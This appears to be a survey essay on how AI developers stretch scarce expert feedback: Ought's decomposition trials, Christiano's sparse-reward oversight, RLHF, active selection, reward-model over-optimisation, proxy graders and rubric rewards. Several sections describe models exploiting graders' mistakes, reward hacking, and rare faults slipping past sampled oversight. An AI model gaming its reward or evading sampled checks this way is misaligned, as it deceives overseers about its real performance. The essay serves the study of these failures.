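|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The full argument, one step per judge | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The 69% figure makes the result look better than it was. The team chose the rules for combining estimates after seeing the data, separately for each row, to accept as many true claims as possible while rarely accepting false ones. The same procedure gave 55% for judges who had no evidence to work from. Three other rules the team tried on the full arguments gave 67%, 59% and 55%. Ought's staff had also written the claims and the arguments, knowing what the experiment was for.

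The first split, from a bare claim to a claim with evidence, clearly helped judges. The second may have added nothing, since Ought could not show a significant difference between the last two rows. It also required about 32 judgements for each full argument, compared with seven for each claim with quotations.

Decomposition itself caused some of the mistakes. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning that they were immature adults. Details elsewhere in the review made this clear, but no quotation within the length limit could show it. In other cases, judges had the information they needed but did not notice that part of a claim had no evidence behind it. The researchers concluded that judges could use the method to tell some good arguments from bad ones, but disagreed too much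 for it to be dependable. They expected larger trees and written rebuttals to help, but had not tested either.

### How small errors add up

Under Ought's rule, one mistaken rejection is enough to sink a true claim. Suppose an argument has 20 steps and judges get each one right 98% of the time, with independent errors. The chance that they get all 20 right is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

About a third of true claims would therefore fail. To bring that down to 5%, judges would have to be right about each step 99.7% of the time.

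False claims are less of a problem under this rule. If the argument for a false claim has one bad step, judges will reject the claim at least 98% of the time, however long the argument is. In training, the rule would waste many good answers, but that is safer than rewarding bad ones. The rule relies on the bad step looking bad to someone who sees only that step, and in the activists' case the step didn't look bad.

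A book summary can be good despite many more mistakes. With 200 passages and 98% accuracy on each, there is less than a 2% chance that every passage summary is right. But most of the mistakes concern details that the next level leaves out. The damaging mistakes concern things that every level repeats, such as who the main character is.

One remedy is to have three people judge each step and go with the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 0.12% of steps, and the chance of getting all 20 steps right rises from 67% to about 98%. This takes 60 judgements instead of 20.

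The benefit is much smaller if the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose 1% of steps mislead every judge, and individual slips account for the rest of the 2% error rate. Three judges then get all 20 steps right only about 81% of the time, and adding more judges cannot raise this above 82%. A better check would use different information. For the activists, one person who had read the whole review would have helped more than any number of judges with the same two quotations.

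Errors can also be correlated across steps. In the extreme case, one misunderstanding makes a judge wrong about all 20 steps in 2% of arguments and about none in the rest. The judge then gets every step right in 98% of arguments, many more than if the errors were independent. But when the judge is wrong, the 20 wrong judgements are consistent with each other, so comparing them won't reveal the mistake.

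The 98% may not last in training either, because a model rewarded for the judges' approval can learn to produce more of the kinds of steps they misjudge.

### Splitting up the evaluation of safety research

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, applies these concerns to a much harder task. It considers a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research into whether the next, more capable model is safe. Someone then has to turn this research into an estimate of the risk. No person can reliably judge such an estimate as a whole, so an obvious idea is to split it into parts.

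Their first objection is that some of the parts will still be hard to judge. For example, one part might be to judge how much people can learn about the next model from an experiment on a deliberately misaligned test model. Experts can disagree about this even when they have all the facts, and a mistake could invalidate the whole assessment. The researchers accept that splitting is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often that is true of safety research.

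The second objection is about combining judgments of the parts into a judgment of the whole. Imagine ten papers, each of which concludes that the new model is safe and has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is false in a way that undermines them all, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%. A judge could assess every paper correctly, including its 20% chance of error, and still be far too confident in the conclusion.

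Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI agents make this worse because copies of one model share the same training and are likely to share blind spots. Agents also produce more papers than people can read. Having an agent pick out the few papers that matter most would take less work, but the assessment would then depend on the agent's choice, which is hard to check.

Human research has many of the same weaknesses, but science has still made progress because later experiments expose earlier mistakes. The researchers reply that a mistaken safety assessment may come to light only after a dangerous model is in use. This is an argument, not an experimental result, and its importance depends on how strongly the errors are correlated in practice. The researchers suggest measuring this kind of failure on tasks that experts can check but non-experts can't, and on finished research projects that are too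 recent for the model to have seen. The book trial used a similar design, since people who had read the books could show how wrong the judgements of the pieces were.

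## Judging only a sample of the model's behaviour

Splitting a judgement into parts makes each part easier but can hide faults that show only in the whole. Developers can instead have experts make the whole judgement, but less often. In ten thousand hours, experts can make 200,000 judgements of three minutes each or 20,000 of half an hour each. If the model learns as much from the 20,000, developers get better judgements without using more of the experts' time.

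Paul Christiano has described the same condition in terms of computation. If the overseer takes ten times as much computation to run as the model in training, oversight is practical as long as developers consult it on fewer than one in ten of the model's actions. At one in ten, oversight takes as much computation as running the model. He also said that even a tenfold slowdown might be a minor drawback compared with giving up reinforcement learning, depending on how well reinforcement learning works.

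### Why feedback is hard to reuse

In his Arbital essay *Efficient feedback*, Christiano explained why feedback costs so much. In image classification, people label a set of pictures once and researchers use the labels to train many models. This works less well for question answering. A model trained to match a database of human answers gets no credit for a good answer that differs from the human one. It also learns to guess when it doesn't know something a person would, even though admitting ignorance would be better.

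Scoring the model's own answers avoids both problems, but the scores apply only to that model's answers. As the model improves, it gives answers that nobody has scored yet, and the developers of the next model have to start again. Christiano thought the expense of repeated scoring held back safety research in particular, because many ideas for keeping AI systems under control need more human involvement than ordinary training does.

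He calls the setting in which few labels suffice *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task many times, and each attempt is called an episode. It should do well in every episode, but the overseer reveals the true reward in only a few. The others still have some use because they show which situations come up and what the model's actions lead to.

Developers can choose at random which episodes the overseer judges. Judging a thousand randomly chosen episodes is enough to measure an 80% success rate to within about 2.5 percentage points, whether the model has run ten thousand episodes or ten million. Because the model can't predict which episodes will be judged, the objective is still the overseer's approval across all episodes. But with random sampling, an expert overseer spends much of their time on routine cases that teach the model nothing new.

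*Active selection* sends the overseer the cases where a judgement is likely to be most informative. Developers can also let a reward model score the episodes that the overseer doesn't see. They usually combine these methods, and most of the reported savings depend on a reward model, which changes the objective.

Christiano hoped to avoid that change by treating an easily evaluated proxy as a hint. The learner would mostly follow the hint early in training, then rely increasingly on the true reward, which is harder to evaluate but would define success throughout. Readers of his proposals doubted that a learner that sees the true reward so rarely could keep up with one that sees it every time, and the question remains open.

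Some recent evidence suggests that a few true labels can stabilise training on mostly unlabelled problems. When language models are trained to reason, methods that reward a model only for agreeing with itself often collapse late in training, apparently because they reinforce wrong reasoning. *TraPO* (2026) adds a small labelled set and trains on an unlabelled problem only if the model's progress on it resembles its progress on the labelled ones. Software can check the answers to such reasoning problems, so the result is little evidence about tasks where the label is an expert's opinion.

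### Learning from a few hours of human judgement

The reward-model approach became practical for large neural networks in 2017, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues used an early form of RLHF in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games without giving them the score. While an agent trained against the reward model, the software repeatedly picked pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour. A person chose the better clip, called them equal or declined to compare them, and the reward model kept training on the growing set of comparisons.

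The reward model assigns each clip a total reward, r₁ or r₂, and predicts the person's choice by the *Bradley-Terry* formula:

P(person prefers clip 1) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

If the first clip scores one point higher, for example, the formula predicts that the person will choose it 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's actual choices. The researchers also allowed for a 10% chance that the person had answered at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

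Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. On the robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true score. The Atari results, with 5,500 comparisons, were mixed. In the driving game Enduro, training on human feedback beat one standard algorithm trained on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The researchers also spent less than an hour making 900 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task that had no score.

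Christiano and colleagues report in the paper that a person judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions. The abstract published with the conference proceedings gives a figure of about 0.1%, which fits the paper's claim to have cut the need for feedback by a factor of roughly 1,000. That saving made the method affordable, but the judges were also about as cheap as human judges can be. A person can see within a few seconds whether a robot has landed on its feet, but needs longer to judge a program or a legal argument.

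### Feedback only at the start

When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the beginning of training, some agents learned bizarre behaviour. In Pong, a simple tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played extremely long rallies. The comparisons covered only the agent's early, unskilled play. As the agent changed, it reached situations that nobody had judged, and the reward model had to extrapolate. The researchers concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training.

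They also tried active selection, training several reward models on different random samples of the comparisons and sending people the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. This disagreement was a crude measure of how informative a comparison would be, and on some tasks the method did worse than picking pairs at random.

Selection worked better in OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), a study of reward models that check each step of a maths solution. The researchers mostly chose solutions that reached a wrong answer but that a reward model had rated highly. Each of these contained a mistake the reward model had missed, so labelling it was bound to be useful. They estimated that this made labels about 2.6 times as valuable as labels on solutions picked uniformly, although a larger reward model supplied the labels in that comparison. This method requires knowing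 the right answer in advance, which nobody does on most tasks that need an expert judge. One later attempt to choose which samples an expert should grade brought no gain.

### Choosing the most informative comparison

Google DeepMind reported a much larger saving in March 2026. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a version of the language model Gemma with nine billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts, covering subjects from coding to reading comprehension. For each prompt, the model wrote two responses and a judge picked one. The researchers compared four ways of using the choices:

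| Method | Which responses the judge compares | When the models learn |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two from the original model | After all choices are in |
| Periodic | Two from the latest retrained model | After every 25,600 choices, from scratch |
| Online | Two at random from 16 by the current model | After every 64 choices |
| Information-directed | The most informative two of the 16 | After every 64 choices |

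The online methods address the problem seen in Pong, because the judge always evaluates the model's current behaviour. Models trained with earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then collapse. The training signal for a response was the predicted chance that it would beat its rival, minus one half, so a response with a 70% chance got +0.2 and its rival got −0.2. The researchers found that adding a small positive number to every signal, which they call an affirmative nudge, prevented the collapse.

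An ensemble of 100 small networks, attached to the reward model, helps find the most informative pair of responses for the judge to compare. Each network combines a fixed random part with a part that learns from the judge's choices. Training makes the networks' predictions similar on familiar kinds of responses, but the random parts tend to keep them different on unfamiliar ones. From the 120 possible pairs of 16 responses, the software sends the judge the pair for which the predictions vary most.

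Choosing the pairs on which the networks disagree most is different from choosing the pairs they rate as nearly equal. If all 100 networks give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, the variance is zero, because they agree that the two are equally good. If half give the first response a 90% chance and half give it 10%, the judge's choice will show which half is wrong. In one example, the model had to classify the sentiment of a comment about drinking water. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

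The information-directed method did as well with fewer than 20,000 choices as the offline method did with 200,000. Part of this improvement comes from updating the models during training, since the periodic and online methods also did much better than the offline one.

The researchers also projected that a million choices would do the work of a billion, a 1,000-fold saving. To get this figure, they fitted a curve to each method's win rate, the average chance that the judge prefers the trained model's response to the original model's. Both curves have the form

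w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of choices and a and b are constants fitted to the data. They then had to extend the offline curve from 200,000 choices to a billion, which is 5,000 times as far as the measurements go. Both curves flatten as they approach 100%, so a small error in either could change the projected saving enormously. The tenfold saving is a measurement, and the 1,000-fold saving is a guess about a range that nobody has explored.

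A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, made every judgment in this experiment in place of people, including those that determined the final win rates. It had been trained on real human choices. The results therefore show how quickly a model can learn to satisfy this reward model, but they don't show whether people would have preferred the same responses. Asghari and colleagues did not aim to give enough detail for others to reproduce the work, so an independent check would first have to fill in the missing details.

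### What a tenfold saving would buy

If the saving carries over to human experts, developers could replace three-minute judgements with half-hour ones and pay for the same number of hours. They would also need more computation, because the online methods generate 16 responses for each prompt that goes to the judge and another 16 for a prompt that doesn't. Generating these 32 responses per label costs little compared with half an hour of an expert's time.

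Waiting could be a bigger problem. In offline training, any number of experts can work at once because all the responses exist before judging starts, but in online training the next batch doesn't exist until the model has learned from the last one. Twenty thousand judgements in batches of 64 make about 313 batches. If each batch takes half an hour to judge, the run needs at least 156 hours of judging time, or about 20 eight-hour working days. Having more than 64 experts wouldn't shorten this, because each batch has only 64 responses. Larger batches would shorten the wait but make the judged responses more out of date. A team with a six-month lead can tolerate a month's delay, but less easily if it has to repeat the run several times.

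### Training too hard against a reward model

The savings from judging only a sample depend on the reward model being right about responses the judge never saw. The reward model gets less reliable as training goes on, because the learner keeps moving towards whatever scores highly. *Over-optimisation* begins when further training raises the reward model's score but lowers the true score.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of a six-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the true scores and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, optimised language models against the proxies, and tracked how the gold score changed.

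They measured how far the optimised model had moved from the original by the *KL divergence*, which compares the probabilities that the two models assign to the same responses. In their formulas, d is the square root of this divergence. One way to optimise is *best-of-n*, in which the model writes n responses and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For best-of-n, the true score R followed

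R = d × (α − β × d)

For reinforcement learning, it followed

R = d × (α − β × log d)

The constant α describes how fast the true score rises at first, and β how strongly the proxy's faults drag it down later. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n gives:

| Responses to choose from | Distance d | True score |
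|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 2.9 | 0.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.6 | 0.38 |
| 24,000,000 | 4.0 | 0 |

Choosing from 24 million responses is then no better than taking the first one. The proxy score keeps rising roughly in proportion to d, so developers who watch only the proxy see steady progress. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

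Part of the shortfall comes from ordinary noise. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus an independent random error with the same variance. Responses that score two points above the mean on the proxy are then, on average, only one point above the mean in true score. Gao and colleagues connect this effect with α. Noise of this kind halves the gain in the true score but never makes it fall.

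They mostly attribute the fall to responses unlike any the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to score answers by their length. Optimisation then produces answers much longer than any in that data, and at those lengths the pattern no longer holds.

Larger proxy reward models and more labels both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Developers often add a penalty that reduces the reward as the model moves away from the original, but in these experiments the penalty worked like stopping training early. It did not improve the true score at a given distance from the original model, although Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their settings.

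Fresh labels should help more, because they let developers retrain the reward model on what the learner now does. If developers divide the same total distance into k rounds and collect new labels for each, the formula implies a gain of β × d × log k, so sixteen rounds would gain twice as much as four. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it. They assumed that α and β stay the same from round to round, and they expected the result to fail once the rounds became very short. The result fits the Pong failure and the advantage of online updates in the Gemma experiment.

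Gao and colleagues' set-up treats the gold score as the truth, so it can't show what happens when a learner also exploits the overseer. More labels from the same overseer would not fix that. The models of 2022 were also too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues cautioned that their formulas might not hold for models that can.

Over-optimisation also occurs in some newer methods that train the language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods too, with verdicts from GPT-4 in place of the gold score. Correcting for a preference for long answers did not prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

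### How much optimisation the labels can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the number of labels affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which the quality of possible responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and developers learn nothing about the rest, so they can do no better than pick the best of the responses compared.

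The best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. The best of 100 is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 only about 3.9. Moving far from the original model is subject to a similar limit. With K as the allowed KL divergence and p as the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, the two limits combine into

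gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If K is well below the logarithm, the developers have paid for labels that they aren't using. If K is well above it, the labels provide no information to guide further optimisation, which risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes. The allowed divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of labels, so ten times as many labels justify an increase of only about 2.3 in K.

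In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, a reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled M comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, to train much smaller reward models. The highest true score that best-of-n reached grew almost exactly in line with √(log M). A curve in log M fitted nearly as well, and slightly better for the smallest reward model when the labels contained noise, so the exact shape is less certain than the slow growth. They have not yet tested the rule with human preferences or by training a language model against the reward.

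This strengthens the case for paying for better judges, even if they make fewer comparisons. With p = 1, going from 200,000 comparisons to 20,000 lowers the limit by only about 9%, and experts who notice things that quick raters miss could easily more than make up for that. The case is weaker when few responses are relevant to any one prompt. If p is one in a thousand, the same cut lowers the limit by about 21%.

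The limit is compatible with the savings in the Gemma experiment because Aouad and colleagues assume that developers choose the pairs without knowing anything about their quality, whereas the online methods use each answer to choose the next question. Aouad and colleagues leave choosing pairs this way for later work.

### A fault in one episode out of 10,000

All these results concern average quality, and a model can have an excellent average and still do something terrible now and then. Suppose a model runs 10 million episodes in training and an expert judges 0.1% of them, chosen at random. One episode in 10,000 contains a serious fault. There are then 1,000 faulty episodes, but the expert judges only 10,000 in all and can expect to see one. The chance of seeing none is

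(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37

To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, the expert would need to make about 30,000 judgements, which would take 15,000 hours at half an hour each. Even if the expert recognised the fault, one example might not be enough, because a reward model that needs thousands of comparisons to learn what people generally prefer is unlikely to learn much from a single one.

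Sampling is better at catching faults that training rewards. If the reward model gives faulty episodes high scores, the learner will produce more of them. After seven doublings, the fault occurs in 1.28% of episodes, and the next 10,000 judgements should include about 128 cases. Regular random checks are a reasonable defence against over-optimisation because it tends to make its symptoms common.

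Checks on a sample of the model's behaviour are a poor defence against faults that depend on rare circumstances. For example, a model that manages a company's servers might delete the only backup if a disk fills up at the wrong moment. Training doesn't make disks fill up more often, so the fault stays rare however long training goes on.

Active selection helps only if something marks the episode as unusual. An ensemble may not flag the deleted backup if all its members learned from labels that marked deleting files to free space as acceptable. The software in the Gemma experiment also chose only among responses to a prompt it had already drawn, and did not search for prompts that might bring out a fault. Asghari and colleagues list that search as future work.

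### Looking harder where the stakes are high

Christiano suggests *importance sampling* for decisions that differ greatly in importance. Developers show the model high-stakes decisions more often than they naturally occur, and scale down the reward for each by the same factor. If such decisions make up one episode in 10,000, developers might show them 100 times as often and divide the reward by 100. The decisions keep the same total weight, but the model trains on them more often and no single enormous reward destabilises training.

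The same idea can help choose which episodes the expert judges. Suppose a filter that takes little compute flags 1% of the 10 million episodes, and the flagged ones include 900 of the 1,000 faults. The expert judges 5,000 flagged episodes and 5,000 others. About 45 of the flagged ones will be faulty, compared with about one in the purely random sample. To keep the averages right, each judgement of a flagged episode counts for 20 episodes, and each of the other judgements counts for 1,980.

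The filter misses 100 faults, which are spread over 9.9 million episodes. The expert has about a 5% chance of seeing even one of them, compared with nearly 10% in a random sample of 10,000 episodes. The chance is lower because more effort goes where developers expect trouble, which leaves less for trouble they don't expect.

One reader of Christiano's proposal objected more generally that it seems hard to oversample high-stakes decisions without knowing what they will be. The reader tentatively suggested waiting until a very large reward turns up, then lowering it and showing similar cases more often. For the server model, this would mean waiting until the expert happens to judge a deleted backup, which has a 37% chance of never happening in the example above.

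The same reader doubted that a few evaluations of a complicated reward contain enough information to determine it. If they don't, better sampling won't be enough, and the learner would need another source of information about the overseer's goals, such as written instructions or examples of good work.

Christiano thought nobody really knew how to handle decisions that are both very rare and very important, and he expected some fundamental limits on what a learner could achieve from so few examples. He proposed simulating such situations so that the model could make its mistakes where they do no harm. Developers could fill up a simulated disk a thousand times in an afternoon and have an expert judge every attempt, but they can only simulate situations that somebody has anticipated.

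## A cheap grader trained to copy an expensive expert

Retraining a grader on fresh expert judgements should keep a model from exploiting the grader's mistakes for long, but Gao and colleagues derived this from a formula and did not test it. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested this on language models and counted the expert judgements it took. Their method is meant for work such as fiction, where an expert can tell good from bad but has time to judge only a small share of what a model writes. The expert gives each judgement as a score with a written explanation.

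Training runs in a loop:

1. The expert critiques and scores a batch of the model's outputs.
2. The researchers use this feedback to turn a cheaper language model into a proxy grader.
3. The model trains against the proxy grader's scores, while the expert scores an occasional sample.
4. When the expert's scores start to fall, the researchers stop, buy feedback on the model's latest outputs, update the grader and resume training.

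With some kinds of grader, they updated after a fixed number of training steps instead of waiting for the fall.

### Stories and experiment plans

In the first of two settings, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, wrote 1,000-word stories on given topics. The expert was Claude Opus 4.1, a much larger model from Anthropic. Its instructions were to look for logical coherence and sound technique, and to mark down clichés and philosophical musing. It wrote a critique of each story, then scored it from 0 to 100.

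In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, read proposals for AI alignment research and planned the best first experiment for each. Each plan had to be detailed enough to carry out without further decisions and small enough for one person to finish in about a week on a budget of $30,000 a month. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the plans on a scale where 50 meant the work of a median alignment researcher and 100 that of a world-class one.

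Because the experts were models, the researchers could train on the expert's judgement of every output. This let them measure how much worse the results were with methods that used fewer expert judgements.

### How much of the gain survived

Training directly on the expert took on the order of 100,000 judgements. It raised the expert's score by 39 points for stories and 18 points for plans. Ye and Benton compared every cheaper method with these gains, using a measure called *performance gap recovered*:

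gap recovered = (gain from training on the proxy) / (gain from training on the expert)

A proxy grader that raised the expert's score for stories by 31 points would therefore recover about 80% of the gap. The bottom of the scale is a proxy grader with no expert feedback. The judgement counts in the table are rough because the researchers reported most of the savings as multiples.

| Grader used in training | Stories: expert judgements | Stories: gap recovered | Plans: expert judgements | Plans: gap recovered |
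|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expert | 100,000 | 100% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Proxy, fine-tuned on more feedback | 33,000 (3 times fewer) | 100% | 10,000 (10 times fewer) | 100% |
| Proxy, fine-tuned on less feedback | 5,000 (up to 20 times fewer) | about 80% | – | – |
| Proxy, feedback in its prompt | 2,000 (50 times fewer) | up to 35% | 3,300 (30 times fewer) | up to 35% |
| Proxy, no expert feedback | none | 8% | none | 39% |

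Fine-tuning the grader's parameters on the feedback clearly worked better than putting the feedback in its prompt. For plans, the prompted graders did no better than the grader with no feedback, so those 3,300 judgements, used this way, brought no measurable improvement. Ye and Benton suggest that a more capable model benefits less from being told how to grade.

If human experts took half an hour per judgement and charged $100 an hour, the full gain for plans would cost about $500,000 instead of $5 million. For stories, the first 80% of the gain would cost about $250,000 and the last 20% another $1.4 million. The last 20% might cost less, since the researchers blamed the shortfall in the smaller runs mainly on instability in the later rounds, which better training settings might prevent.

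The smallest fine-tuning run for stories started with 3,000 expert judgements and added 1,500 at each update. Between updates, Qwen wrote 32,000 stories, so the expert judged fewer than one in 20 of them. A hundred human experts could make 1,500 half-hour judgements in one working day. For a team trying to keep its lead, a few large batches are much easier to manage than the hundreds of small ones in the Gemma experiment.

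When the researchers restarted training on stories from the original Qwen model, the second- and third-round graders recovered the whole gap, but the first-round grader, which had learned only from the original model's stories, did not. So a team could keep a late-round grader and use it for another run on the same task. For plans, over-optimisation set in more suddenly, and updating the grader again often brought it little closer to the expert.

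All these percentages are uncertain because the researchers ran each method only once or twice, and runs that differed only in random seed gave noticeably different results. A difference of two points in the expert's score is 5% of the gap for stories and 11% for plans.

A finding that the gap was fully recovered also holds only for the kind of task on which researchers measured it. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) compares reward models trained on a weaker model's labels with reward models trained on true ones. On familiar data, the best method did as well with weak labels as with true ones. In a new domain, it fell 5.45 points short of a model trained on true labels from that domain, but a model trained on true labels from the original domain would also have lost 5.22 of those points. A cheap grader trained to copy an expert may thus generalize nearly as well as a model trained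 on the expert directly, even when both generalize poorly.

### Why the critiques mattered more than the scores

Ye and Benton also trained a grader on scores alone, with as many expert judgements as the largest story run used. Qwen began to over-optimise against it within 200 steps of every update. Each update brought the grader back into agreement with the expert on Qwen's current stories, but the agreement collapsed after a few hundred more steps. The grader trained on critiques stayed in agreement with the expert for much longer.

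One likely reason is that a critique contains far more information than a score from 0 to 100, which carries less than seven bits. In a critique, the expert might write that a story's ending contradicts its opening, and a grader that learns to check for contradictions can find them in stories very different from those it trained on. A grader trained only on scores may instead learn to reward something that happened to go with high scores in the last batch, such as a melancholy tone.

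However, the two graders differed in how they scored as well as in what they were trained on. The score-only grader produced a number directly, while the other wrote a critique first. Some of the second grader's advantage may therefore come from working through the story while grading, rather than from training on the expert's critiques.

Another experiment gives better evidence that the critiques themselves were useful. The researchers showed the proxy grader the expert's critique of a story, without the score, and had it write its own evaluation. They threw out evaluations that mentioned the critique, then fine-tuned the grader to write the rest without seeing the critique. This recovered about 80% of the gap, as much as training on both critiques and scores from the same number of judgements.

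That helps anyone who wants to use human experts, who may find it easier to explain what is wrong with a story than to choose between scores of 63 and 66. But explanations take time. If writing one turns a half-hour judgement into an hour's work, a tenth as many judgements would still take a fifth as many hours.

Earlier work also found that written feedback could reduce the data needed. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, 2024), training with written feedback matched a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on summarisation with 20% of the samples.

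Fine-tuning on too few story critiques made the grader agree with the expert less than before, and the researchers needed somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 critiques to get past this point. A team that can collect only a few hundred expert judgements has to rely on prompting, which recovered about a third of the gap at best.

### The cost of knowing when to stop

Expert feedback went into the prompt in two main ways. In one, the proxy grader saw examples that the expert had already graded. In the other, a language model read stories that both graders had judged, worked out where the graders disagreed, and wrote a scoring guide for the proxy. The guide had to get the ranking of stories right more than their exact scores. The training algorithm compares each story only with seven others on the same topic, so a grader that gives every story ten points too many does no harm.

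Neither method needs many graded examples, since a prompt has limited room. Much of the expert budget went instead on checking whether over-optimisation had begun. These checks require many scores because stories vary so much in quality. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the researchers want to detect a one-point fall in the average with 95% confidence. The expert would have to score about 770 stories before the fall and 770 after, which would use up three quarters of a budget of 2,000.

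Ye and Benton looked for other warning signs, but found none that could replace the checks. The expert's score sometimes fell while the proxy grader's scores still agreed with the expert's to some extent, although such agreement should in theory push the model in the right direction. Measuring the agreement reliably took about 1,000 expert judgements anyway. They also tried a mathematical estimate of how each training step would change the expert's score, but it nearly always predicted an improvement, even while the score was dropping. They suspect this is because models can fail abruptly, for example when their answers become incoherent or far too long.

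They also tried to save judgements by sending the expert the most informative samples, but this did not help. One reason may be that the checks need a representative sample, so selection can improve only the small part of the budget that goes into the prompt. Written feedback may also leave less to gain from selection, because a critique of almost any story shows something about what the expert values, unlike a choice between two nearly identical responses in the Gemma experiment.

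Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a signal for when to stop training that requires no outside judge. They trained models to satisfy *rubrics*, lists of criteria for a good answer. At intervals, they had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities get closer as the model learns to do what the rubric asks without being shown it.

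When Mahmoud and colleagues used a weak grader, this gap stopped closing within 100 steps of when a panel of three stronger models gave its highest scores. The weak grader's own scores kept rising almost to the end of training. If tracking the gap works as well in other settings, it could save much of the time experts now spend on checks. But the gap measures progress towards the rubric, so it might not reveal faults the rubric leaves out.

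### When the expert is itself a model

Like Gao and colleagues, Ye and Benton treated a model's score as the truth. If Opus 4.1 scores ambiguous endings too highly, direct training will teach Qwen to write them, and a proxy grader that copies this bias will recover more of the gap. The experiments therefore can't show whether the expert's scores were worth copying.

Human experts would also be harder to copy. They disagree with each other, get tired and change their minds, while a single model with fixed instructions is more consistent, even if its scores vary somewhat. Language models may also share habits of judgement. Haiku and Opus come from the same company, which might help explain why the untrained grader for plans recovered 39% of the gap without any expert feedback. With human experts, calculating the gap recovered would require paying for the 100,000 judgements that the method is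 supposed to avoid.

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, provide some evidence from people on a similar task. They trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters to write research plans. Another model extracted research goals and a ten-item rubric for each from published papers, and a frozen copy of the original Qwen model graded the plans against the rubrics. No expert took part in training. Afterwards, 25 machine-learning experts compared plans from before and after training for 100 goals. Three experts assessed each goal, and each comparison took 45 minutes, for a total of 225 hours.

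The experts preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time. They found these plans sounder and better at meeting the requirements, but rated them clearer only 44% of the time and more feasible only 36% of the time. The plans had grown more complex, and the grader did not detect it. Goel and colleagues used a stronger model as a check, and its scores for efficiency in cost and effort fell while the grader's rose. The two graders' overall scores began to diverge after about 120 steps, so the researchers used the version from step 100.

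They also had three leading models grade the plans. The models' majority verdict agreed only weakly with the human experts', with a Cohen's kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model's verdict on a single research plan is therefore a poor substitute for a human expert's, even if averages over many plans lead to the same conclusion. Ye and Benton used different models and instructions, but the result is a reason to doubt that a tenth as many judgements would be enough to copy a human expert on research plans.

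### Writing the expert's standards down as a rubric

A rubric saves expert time because experts can write down their standards once and leave a model to apply them. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), an early version of the method, each prompt has its own weighted criteria. A language model checks which ones an answer meets, and the reward is usually a weighted sum:

reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)

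Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. A maths problem with a known answer is the special case with one criterion.

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needed very little expert time. Researchers at the investment company Vanguard trained a small model to rewrite users' questions as search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, which would take about 50 hours at half an hour each. The researchers turned the explanations into four criteria, such as whether the rewrite kept the names and dates in the question. They checked the resulting grader against the experts' grades before using it to train the model.

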